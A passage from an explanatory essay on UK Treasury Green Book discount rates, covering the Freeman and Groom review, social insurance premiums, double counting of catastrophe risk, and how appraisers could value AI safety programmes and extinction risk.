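The first project does its damage when people are least able to bear it, so it carries a higher discount rate. The protective project delivers most when an extra pound is worth most, so it carries a lower rate of 1.65 percent. Its expected benefit, including the disaster, is £108 million, which is worth £91.5 million today at that rate but only £76.6 million at the Green Book's 3.5 percent. A department using the Green Book rate would therefore reject the project at a cost of £85 million, although its true value exceeds that cost by £6.5 million.

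L adds 1 percentage point to the discount rate for every project, but protective projects need a negative premium. Freeman and Groom therefore conclude that L "risks penalising these projects 'unfairly'". A government official who answered their survey made the same complaint. The official wrote that the Treasury discounts long-term benefits partly because a war or other shock might prevent them, but that those are the conditions in which spending on resilience may matter most.

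The gap between the discount rates for the two kinds of project depends heavily on μ. If μ is 2, the rates are 5.95 percent for the project that fails and 2.04 percent for the one that protects, so the gap is almost 4 percentage points instead of 1.4.

### The two adjustments of minus 0.5 percent

Freeman and Groom recommend two separate adjustments, each of minus 0.5 percentage points. The first, which they call R, lowers their estimate of the risk-free rate to allow for rare disasters, and it affects all projects. The second is a premium for social insurance projects, which would replace the 1 percent added for ordinary ones. It would bring the rate for social insurance down to 1.5 percent in the first 30 years, but a department would need the Treasury's explicit permission to use it.

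Freeman and Groom estimate R with two models of economic disaster. The first follows the economist Robert Barro and assumes a 1.7 percent chance each year that consumption falls by 29 percent. That lowers the risk-free rate by 1.63 percentage points when μ is 1.25, the value the review recommends. The second follows a 2013 model by Pindyck and Wang in which disasters vary in size. Freeman and Groom fit it to British consumption since 1831, which fell by more than 5 percent only in 1916, 1917, 1921, 1940 and 2020. The average loss in those years was about 10 percent, and the model lowers the risk-free rate by 0.74 percentage points.

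Their choice of 0.5 is a judgement, and it is smaller than either result. A smaller figure may be right, because 0.35 of the 0.74 points comes from lower average growth and the other 0.39 is precautionary. A growth forecast based on past averages already reflects some of that reduction in growth, so subtracting the full 0.74 would count some of it twice.

AI caused none of the five bad years. R therefore covers risks like war, recession and pandemic, and an official who wanted to allow for a survivable AI disaster would have to adjust the rate further. If μ is 1 and AI has a 0.1 percent chance each year of permanently halving consumption, the risk-free rate would fall by roughly another 0.1 percentage points.

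The social insurance premium is also a compromise. The model based on British data gives a premium of minus 0.30 percent for a project that delivers 80 percent more than usual in a disaster, and the Barro version gives minus 0.70 percent. But many protective projects deliver nearly all their benefits in a disaster, so a small yearly premium suits them badly.

A pound that arrives only after consumption has halved should count for about twice as much as a certain pound in the same year, whether the disaster comes in year 10 or year 50. Discounting at 1.5 percent instead of the review's risk-free rate of 2 percent raises the value of a benefit in year 10 by only 5 percent, and doubles the value only for benefits 141 years away. The premium therefore has the right sign but is far too small for severe disasters in the next few decades.

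### Whether AI safety spending counts as insurance

The review defines social insurance projects as those "designed to mitigate severe downside systemic risks to society", which would include most AI safety programmes. But it also describes social insurance projects as yielding their highest returns during acute economic decline. Its examples are pandemic preparedness, counter-terrorism and protection in war. Adding AI safety is an inference, and it holds better for some programmes than others.

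Spending that helps people during a disaster is the closest match to the protective project in the review's example. A government might pay for power stations that staff can run by hand if an AI system disables the controls, or for food reserves in case supply chains fail. Like that project, these would do little in most years and a great deal in a disaster, when people are poor.

Research on controlling AI systems, by contrast, prevents the disaster if it succeeds, so there are no impoverished survivors to receive its benefits. Counter-terrorism also aims to prevent disasters, yet the review treats it as social insurance. The reasoning must be that an appraisal compares the world with the programme to the world without it, where people would have been poor.

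That comparison supports valuing prevention more highly, but by less than the doubling that applies to an extra pound in the disaster. The earlier comparison of small and large losses implies that, with μ at 1, preventing a halving of consumption is worth 39 percent more than the lost money would be worth at normal levels of consumption. Doubling the value of every pound lost would overstate the benefit by 44 percent.

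Martin and Pindyck (2015), in *Averting Catastrophes*, treat prevention as this kind of large change to the economy. They measure its value as the share of consumption society would give up from now on to remove a threat. In their simplest example, two disasters are certain to strike at a future date, and each would halve consumption. With μ at 2, people would give up 33 percent of consumption to prevent one disaster if it were the only threat, but 40 percent if the other were going to happen anyway.

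The second disaster leaves less consumption for the first to destroy, but it also makes each remaining pound more valuable. At the Green Book's μ of 1 these effects cancel, and people would pay 29 percent with or without the second disaster. When μ is above 1, the increase in the value of each pound is the stronger effect, so at the review's 1.25 the second disaster raises what people would pay from 30 to 32 percent. Extinction from another cause lowers what they would pay, because it shortens the future that an AI safety programme would save.

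A government can't just add these values together. In the example with μ at 2, the separate values add up to 80 percent of consumption, but preventing both disasters is worth only 60 percent. If each costs 35 percent to prevent, both pass a separate cost-benefit test, but society does best by preventing only one, because paying for the first makes people poorer and the second payment hurts more. A department that wanted a large budget for AI safety would have to consider what the government already spends on pandemics and nuclear security. Current proposals for AI safety involve far less spending than this example, so the problem is mostly theoretical for now.

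The argument for a lower rate also depends on the benefits being in money, but a catastrophe can do most of its harm by killing people. *Averting Catastrophes that Kill* compares disasters that cause deaths with those that only cause destruction. Martin and Pindyck estimate that people would pay at least as much to avoid a 1 percent chance of death as to avoid losing 5 percent of their consumption. The Green Book values a year of life equally for rich and poor, so the survivors' poverty is no reason to value the lives saved more highly, and a negative premium would be wrong for that part of the benefit.

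The insurance argument does not apply to extinction, because there would be no poor survivors for whom a pound is especially valuable. If a programme reduces the risk of both extinction and survivable disasters, the negative premium suits only the benefit from reducing the risk of survivable disasters.

### If AI disasters come with fast growth

The insurance argument assumes that a disaster leaves people poorer than they would be in an ordinary future. That may not hold if AI brings danger and fast growth together, as in the earlier example of two equally likely futures. A safety programme would then deliver its benefits in a future where an extra pound mattered less.

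A disaster in year 30 that halves consumption would leave people slightly poorer than they are now, because 30 years of 2 percent growth would have raised consumption to only 1.8 times today's level. If AI had raised growth to 3 percent, the survivors would consume 1.2 times as much as people today. The insurance argument would be weaker but would still hold, because that is a third less than they would have consumed with 2 percent growth and no disaster.

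At 10 percent growth, the rate Jones assumed for advanced AI, people would be consuming 17 times as much as today before the disaster and almost nine times as much after it. Food reserves would then go to people much richer than expected under normal growth. The disaster would have to destroy about 90 percent of consumption before an extra pound was worth more than it would have been after 30 years of normal growth, so the premium should be positive for any milder disaster.

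In a close parallel from research on climate policy, *The climate beta* examines whether cutting emissions reduces or increases the total risk to future consumption. Severe warming would make people poorer, which points to a lower discount rate. But uncertainty about technological progress has a stronger effect in the opposite direction, because emissions cuts bring larger benefits in futures where the economy has grown more. The paper concludes that, for periods of up to about a hundred years, cutting emissions has no insurance value for future generations and a relatively high discount rate is appropriate.

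Applying this result to AI is an inference, and the numbers may not carry over. In one respect, there is more reason to expect the pattern with AI, because the same technology could cause both the growth and the disaster, whereas technological progress in the climate study has no effect on emissions.

A higher discount rate does not necessarily make prevention less valuable. *The climate beta* also finds that the expected benefits, before discounting, are larger when they rise with growth. A disaster that halves consumption destroys far more in a rich economy than in a poor one. With μ at 1, the larger loss and the lower value of each pound cancel, so preventing the disaster improves wellbeing equally in either economy. With μ at 1.25, the improvement is about 43 percent smaller after 30 years of 10 percent growth than after 30 years of 2 percent growth. An official who raised the discount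 rate because people would be rich, but estimated the loss from today's consumption, would undervalue the programme.

So a blanket discount rate of 1.5 percent for AI safety would be hard to defend. That rate suits emergency reserves if growth stays near its usual pace, but it could be too low for them in a fast-growing economy, and it does not suit the prevention of extinction.

### Counting the disaster twice

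The lower rate also creates a new way to count a risk twice. Freeman and Groom explain that an appraiser can account for a project's systematic risk either in the discount rate or by replacing the risky benefits with their certainty equivalent, the certain amount that society would consider equally good. For most projects this amount is lower than the expected benefit, but for a protective project it is higher.

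In the review's ten-year example, the protective project has an expected benefit of £108 million and a certainty equivalent of £114.8 million. The certainty equivalent is £6.8 million higher because the project delivers so much of its benefit when people are poor. The official should discount the certainty equivalent at the risk-free rate, since it already includes the adjustment for risk.

A third method is to list the possible futures and weight the benefits in each by how much an extra pound would matter there. If a pound in the disaster counts about twice as much as one in a normal year ten, the total is £117.1 million. The correct rate for this method is 2.46 percent, the risk-free rate with no disaster risk in it, because the weights already account for both the premium and R.

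| Benefit the official discounts | Amount | Correct rate | Correct value | Value if the official uses 1.65% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected benefit | £108.0m | 1.65% | £91.5m | £91.5m |
| Certainty equivalent | £114.8m | 2.26% | £91.5m | £97.3m |
| Benefits weighted by the value of a pound | £117.1m | 2.46% | £91.5m | £99.2m |

All three methods give the same answer when used correctly. Combining the lower rate with a certainty equivalent overvalues the project by 6 percent, and combining it with weighted benefits overvalues the project by 8 percent. Counting an AI hazard twice undervalues the project.

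The error is larger for later benefits. On the review's recommended rates, discounting a certainty equivalent at 1.5 percent instead of 2 percent overstates a benefit in year 30 by 16 percent. If the official has weighted the disaster directly, the review's formula without R gives a rate of 2.375 percent, and using 1.5 percent instead overstates the benefit by 29 percent.

Officials working on AI are especially likely to make this mistake because a serious appraisal of an AI disaster would normally describe the disaster and its survivors in detail. If that appraisal already gives extra weight to the survivors' poverty, the department has no grounds to request the social insurance rate as well.

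## Ways to count AI catastrophe risk once

To avoid counting a risk twice, an official needs to know what the discount rate already includes. Freeman and Groom would make that easier by giving the catastrophe allowance, L, a single meaning unrelated to extinction.

### What the review recommends

The review sets a rate of 3 percent for standard projects, combining a risk-free rate of 2 percent and an L of 1 percent. L keeps its old value but becomes purely a systematic risk premium. Social insurance projects have a premium of minus 0.5 percent, so their rate is 1.5 percent. These figures apply to the first 30 years, and the review sets out separate schedules for later years.

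| Percent a year | Old Green Book rate | Review, standard projects | Review, social insurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate before L or a premium | 2.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| L or premium | 1.0 for catastrophic and systemic risk | 1.0 for systematic risk | −0.5 for systematic risk |
| Discount rate | 3.5 | 3.0 | 1.5 |

The reviewers' formula gives 2.375 percent before any allowance for rare disasters, close to the old 2.5 percent. Their disaster adjustment, R, subtracts 0.5 points, leaving 1.875 percent, which they round to 2 percent. Nearly all of the fall in the standard rate comes from R. Catastrophe risk used to reduce the value of future benefits in a Green Book appraisal, but in the review it increases their value because the disasters R covers leave survivors poorer.

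Freeman and Groom would leave extinction out of both pure time preference and L. For transformational projects and for effects more than 125 years away, they recommend an explicit welfare analysis, which adds up people's wellbeing in each possible future. Many AI safety programmes would qualify on at least one of those grounds.

The review also advises against sensitivity tests on the discount rate. This would seem to end the second calculation, which sets pure time preference to zero. It would also stop a department from expressing its doubts about AI by trying different rates. The department would have to vary the hazard itself, which readers can challenge more easily.

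### What the Treasury accepted

Under the terms of reference, HM Treasury could decide which recommendations to adopt. It published its 19-page response on 28 October 2026, the day of the Budget, according to EconoTimes' *HM Treasury Adds Green Book Discount Rate Review Response* (2026). The University of York reports that ministers accepted 15 of the 23 recommendations in full and five in part. They cut the headline rate from 3.5 to 3 percent and promised to review it every five years.

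HM Treasury updated the Green Book the same day to reflect the changes, and its *Budget 2026 in full* (2026) lists the discounting guidance among the documents issued with the Budget. An official starting an appraisal of a standard project now would therefore begin from 3 percent.

The headline figure doesn't settle what L means, however. The old formula would also produce 3 percent if the Treasury had simply lowered its growth forecast to 1.5 percent:

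0.5 + 1.0 + (1.0 × 1.5) = 3.0 percent

In that version the 1 percent could still be a catastrophe allowance, so an official who added an AI hazard could be counting that risk twice. Anyone who wants to add a hazard should first check how the October guidance defines L.

The five-year review cycle is another reason to keep AI risk out of the rate. The median estimate in AI Impacts' surveys of researchers rose from 5 to 10 percent between 2023 and 2024. If the Treasury had built the 5 percent figure into a rate not due for review until 2031, departments would have used an outdated hazard for most of that time. An appraiser can update a separate hazard whenever the evidence changes.

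### Why the new L no longer overlaps with extinction

A systematic risk premium accounts for whether a project delivers its benefits in good times or bad. An appraiser also needs to account for the chance that extinction leaves no one alive to receive them. Under the review's definition, the discount rate includes the premium but not the adjustment for extinction.

The project that pays £1 billion a year for as long as society survives is worth £33.3 billion at a discount rate of 3 percent. If the hazard of AI extinction is 0.4 percent a year, the correct rate is 3.4 percent and the value falls to £29.4 billion. Adding the hazard to the rate does not double-count the risk. If the annual chance of extinction from all other causes is Stern's 0.1 percent, the rate rises to 3.5 percent, the same as the old Green Book rate. The match is a coincidence, but an official could now explain each part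 of the rate.

An appraisal that uses a fixed 3 percent rate still doesn't count the benefit of a programme that reduces the hazard. If the appraisal includes the hazard, halving it lowers the rate from 3.4 to 3.2 percent and raises the value of the same £1 billion a year by about £1.8 billion.

Leaving extinction out of the discount rate also distorts the appraisal of ordinary projects. If the annual hazard is 0.4 percent, the 3 percent rate overvalues a permanent project by 13 percent but a ten-year project by only 2 percent, which slightly favours longer-lasting projects. The median AI researcher's answer implies a hazard of 0.14 percent if the question ran to 2100, and at that hazard the 3 percent rate overvalues the permanent project by about 5 percent. The Treasury could reasonably accept an error of that size in exchange for a simpler rule, but not the 100 percent error that the same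 omission causes in the benefits of AI safety.

### Four remedies

The most direct remedy is to remove L and model every hazard separately. This had a strong appeal under the old definition, since nobody could say which hazards the 1 percent contained, but it would have taken a lot of work, because any catastrophe the official forgot would have been given a probability of zero. Under the new definition it would be a mistake, because it would remove the risk premium and the official would then discount risky benefits as if they were certain. With hazards of 0.4 percent for AI and 0.1 percent for other causes, the permanent project would appear to be worth £40 billion instead of £28.6 billion.

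A second remedy is to keep a smaller L for the catastrophes that the official has not modelled. Suppose the Treasury had announced that 0.2 points of the old 1 percent were for AI. A department with its own estimate of AI risk would have subtracted 0.2 and added its estimate, leaving the other 0.8 in place. To use this method, officials need only a breakdown of L, which the Treasury has not published. If L is now a risk premium, it contains no allowance for AI to subtract. In that case, the Treasury could publish a background extinction hazard, separate from L, for officials to use unless their own policy changes it.

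The third option is to discount the certainty equivalent of the benefits at the risk-free rate. Suppose a project yields a benefit of £100 in year 30 if society survives, the AI hazard is 0.4 percent a year, and the full 1 percent premium for systematic risk applies. With continuous compounding, the probability of surviving AI is exp(−0.12), so the expected benefit is £88.69. Multiplying that by exp(−0.3) to adjust for systematic risk gives a certainty equivalent of £65.70.

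| What the official discounts | Amount | Rate | Present value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit if society survives, with the hazard in the rate | £100.00 | 3.4% | £36.06 |
| Expected benefit | £88.69 | 3.0% | £36.06 |
| Certainty equivalent | £65.70 | 2.0% | £36.06 |
| Certainty equivalent at the standard rate | £65.70 | 3.0% | £26.71 |
| Expected benefit at the risk-free rate | £88.69 | 2.0% | £48.67 |

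The first three rows give the same value, so an official can use whichever method is most convenient. The last two rows are errors. One deducts the risk premium twice, which undervalues the benefit by 26 percent, and the other omits the premium, which overvalues the benefit by 35 percent. Certainty equivalents suit projects with unusual risks, such as an emergency food reserve, because the official can directly describe what happens in a disaster. They aren't worth the extra work for a bypass.

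None of these three remedies puts a value on being alive, so an appraisal of extinction needs the fourth, a full welfare analysis. The official describes the possible futures, estimates how many people live in each and how well they live, and weights each future's total wellbeing by its probability. The official can still discount wellbeing for pure time preference, but leaves the wealth effect out of the discount rate because the analysis already includes how rich people are in each future.

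The Treasury's μ of 1 implies that wellbeing rises with the logarithm of consumption, and Jones estimates that a year of life in the United States is worth about six times a year's consumption. On these assumptions, halving someone's consumption lowers their wellbeing by 0.69 units a year, while the loss if they are not alive is six units a year. Extinction is therefore nearly nine times as bad per person, per year, as a disaster that halves consumption and kills no one. A programme that cuts the chance of extinction by 0.1 percentage points does more good than one that cuts the chance of halved consumption by 0.5 points, provided the two disasters would strike at the same time and last equally long.

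The weakness of a welfare analysis is that it requires many judgements. The official must choose a value of life, and one below Jones's would narrow the gap between the two disasters. The official must also decide how to count people who have not been born and whether to count people outside the UK. The discount rate doesn't settle those questions either, but a welfare analysis requires the official to answer them publicly.

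Most government appraisals need only the expected benefit, discounted at 3 percent. Explicit welfare analysis, which the review prefers, is better for a programme intended to reduce AI catastrophe risk, because the programme's benefit is a change in the probability that people exist.

### A procedure for an appraiser

An official could combine these methods in six steps.

1. List the catastrophes that could change the proposal's benefits. Separate extinction from disasters that leave survivors, and put ordinary causes of failure, such as obsolescence, into the benefit estimates.
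2. Estimate the hazard of each catastrophe without the policy and then with it. Give the dates and define the event.
3. Check the Treasury's current definition of L. If L is a risk premium, leave it alone. If it still contains catastrophe risk, show how much the result changes when the AI part comes out, and state the size assumed for that part.
4. Adjust for systematic risk once, either in the discount rate or in the benefits.
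5. Calculate the chance of survival with and without the policy, and value each future, including the lives in it. The policy's benefit is the difference between the two totals.
6. Work out the smallest reduction in risk that would justify the cost.

The last step is useful because it doesn't require prior agreement on the probability of catastrophe. Suppose a testing programme costs £2 billion, and the department values the UK's loss from human extinction at £100 trillion, or about £1.4 million per resident. The programme breaks even if it lowers the chance of extinction by 0.002 percentage points. That is 0.2 percent of the risk if the chance of extinction is 1 percent, and 20 percent of the risk if the chance is 0.01 percent.

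The department can ask people who understand the testing whether those fractions are plausible. They may well consider one part in 500 plausible and a fifth absurd. If so, the decision depends on whether the risk is nearer to 1 percent or to 0.01 percent, which is still a hard question but a narrower one than the department started with. If the danger is some years away, the official should discount the benefit to today before comparing it with the cost.

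### The case for one central rate

A Treasury official could still argue that a single rate is more useful than a set of accurate ones. The Treasury has to choose between bids from departments that know far more about their own projects than it does. A common rate lets it compare a rail line with a hospital without first settling how likely a catastrophe is.

If departments chose their own hazard rates, that comparison would no longer work. Suppose one department adds 0.1 percentage points for AI to the 3 percent rate and another adds 1 percentage point. The same £1 billion a year would be worth £32.3 billion in the first department and £25 billion in the second. Ministers might mistake the departments' disagreement about AI for a difference between their projects.

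Departments could also game this discretion. A department that wants money for AI safety has a reason to estimate a high hazard, and one with a weak project has a reason to call it insurance. Moving a permanent project from the 3 percent rate to 1.5 percent doubles its present value, from £33.3 billion to £66.7 billion for each £1 billion of benefits a year. The review's solution is to require the Treasury's permission for the lower rate, and the need for that check is an argument for central control.

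In February 2026 HM Treasury rewrote the Green Book to make it "radically shorter and simpler", and in October it issued separate guidance on keeping business cases proportionate. Building a survival model for every project, even a bypass, would work against both aims by adding effort, and it would change very few decisions.

The probability is perhaps the hardest problem. Published estimates of the AI hazard define catastrophe differently and vary by a factor of more than a thousand. An official who picks one and uses it to calculate a benefit-cost ratio to a decimal place may give ministers a false sense of precision. People who hold this view may think ministers should weigh the risk themselves, outside the calculation, and need not think it is small.

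These are good arguments against letting every department set its own discount rate, but weaker ones against modelling the hazard where a policy changes it. Departments need to assume the same AI hazard for their appraisals to be comparable, but that hazard need not be zero. The Treasury could publish low, central and high values for the hazard and require every AI safety proposal to show results for all three. Departments would then have little room to choose a convenient number, and the Treasury would not have to claim to know the correct value.

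A split is also proportionate, because officials can skip the survival model for most projects and use it only for the few whose whole purpose is to prevent a catastrophe.

The size of the hazard is uncertain, but leaving it out values the programme's main effect at zero, which is the value least likely to be right. The central rate has always been subject to this kind of doubt, as the wide spread of answers on L in the reviewers' survey shows. The official who complained about resilience spending in that survey was objecting to a rate that only appeared neutral.

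Outside groups have mostly wanted to reform the central rate, not abolish it. In its *Response to the UK Government review of discounting in the Green Book*, CETEx, a research centre at the London School of Economics, recommends keeping the Treasury's basic method, which builds the rate from judgements about welfare rather than from the return that money could earn elsewhere. CETEx considers discounting particularly important for transformational projects, such as climate policy. A single social rate is compatible with that concern if appraisers estimate the benefits of those projects properly.

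The Institute and Faculty of Actuaries (IFoA), the UK profession's membership body, set up a group in 2025 to ask whether existing methods suit transformational projects. IFoA's *Shaping the future under uncertainty* describes the group's interest in how public decisions could better reflect uncertainty, resilience and the effects on future generations. The group's report formed part of the evidence for the review. Actuaries price events that may never happen, so they are used to separating the probability of a loss from the interest rate. Applying that practice to AI is an inference from their work, but it supports the same approach as the procedure above, in which everyone uses one rate and the catastrophe is recorded separately.

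### Whether market interest rates bring the risk back

A discount rate could include extinction risk through financial markets even if its formula has no term for that risk. Freeman and Groom check their 2 percent risk-free rate against the yields on gilts, which are UK government bonds. If investors fear extinction, those yields may already reflect it.

The economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish argue that it would be. People save in order to consume later, and a higher chance of extinction makes it less likely that they will be there to do so. They save less, and borrowers have to offer more to attract the money that remains. In the notation used for the Green Book, the real interest rate (the rate after inflation) is roughly

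real rate = δ + h + μg

so an expected extinction hazard, h, of 0.4 percent a year would raise it by 0.4 percentage points.

Suppose the right risk-free rate without AI risk is 1.6 percent, investors' fears about AI raise gilt yields to 2 percent, and the Treasury adopts 2 percent to match the market. An official then adds the 1 percent premium and an explicit AI hazard of 0.4 percent, and discounts at 3.4 percent. The correct rate is 3 percent, because the market rate already included the hazard. The official has counted AI risk twice, independently of L, and undervalues a permanent project by 12 percent.

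The review's method leaves limited room for gilt yields to affect the rate, because Freeman and Groom build it from a formula and use the yields only as a check. Moving from 1.875 to 2 percent added 0.125 points, which is the most the yields could have contributed at that stage. They could have had more influence on R, where the reviewers exercised judgement. If the reviewers had subtracted the 0.74 points estimated by their model of British data instead of 0.5, the risk-free rate would have been about 1.6 percent. This does not show that gilt yields affected the reviewers' choice.

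A discount rate based on market returns would be much more exposed to investors' fears about AI. A rate built from welfare judgements, as CETEx recommends, doesn't rise automatically when those fears grow, which is an extra advantage unrelated to climate policy.

There is little sign that they are frightened in this way. In early 2023, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish concluded from low long-term real interest rates that markets were not expecting transformative AI, whether safe or catastrophic, within the next 30 years. Yields are high now. The Business Times' *UK finance minister vows to keep fiscal position stable through economic storms* (2026) reports a ten-year gilt yield of 5.33 percent on Budget day, but that includes compensation for expected inflation. The real yield is about 2.3 percent if investors expect 3 percent inflation, and about 3.3 percent if they expect 2 percent. That one-point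 difference is larger than most estimates of the AI hazard.

Other causes can explain high yields. Christopher Waller, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, attributed the rise in American yields to worries about government debt and to competition for capital from AI infrastructure, according to The Business Times' *US Fed's Waller says safety premium for Treasuries is gone* (2026). He also thinks investors no longer accept a lower return for the safety of US government bonds. On his account, AI raises interest rates through the cost of building data centres.

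Expected growth makes the signal even harder to read. If investors thought that AI would raise growth from 2 to 3 percent a year, the formula with μ at 1 would add one percentage point to real rates, more than twice the effect of a 0.4 percent hazard. Fear of a disaster with survivors would lower real rates, because people would save more to prepare for it. If investors expected both kinds of disaster, the effects could cancel out and leave real rates unchanged.

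Comparing yields on bonds of different maturities might offer a better test. If investors accepted Hinton's 10 percent chance of extinction within ten years and expected no danger afterwards, the real yield on a ten-year bond would rise by about 1.05 percentage points, but the yield on a 30-year bond would rise by only 0.35 points. Economists could look for that pattern in inflation-linked bonds. They would also need to measure investors' growth expectations, because a decade of fast growth followed by ordinary growth would produce a similar pattern.

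Until someone can separate these effects, officials have no sound basis for subtracting an AI hazard from the 2 percent. The Treasury could still reduce the problem at its next five-yearly review by publishing the risk-free rate its formula gives before any comparison with gilts. If the final rate were higher, officials would know how much of it came from the market.
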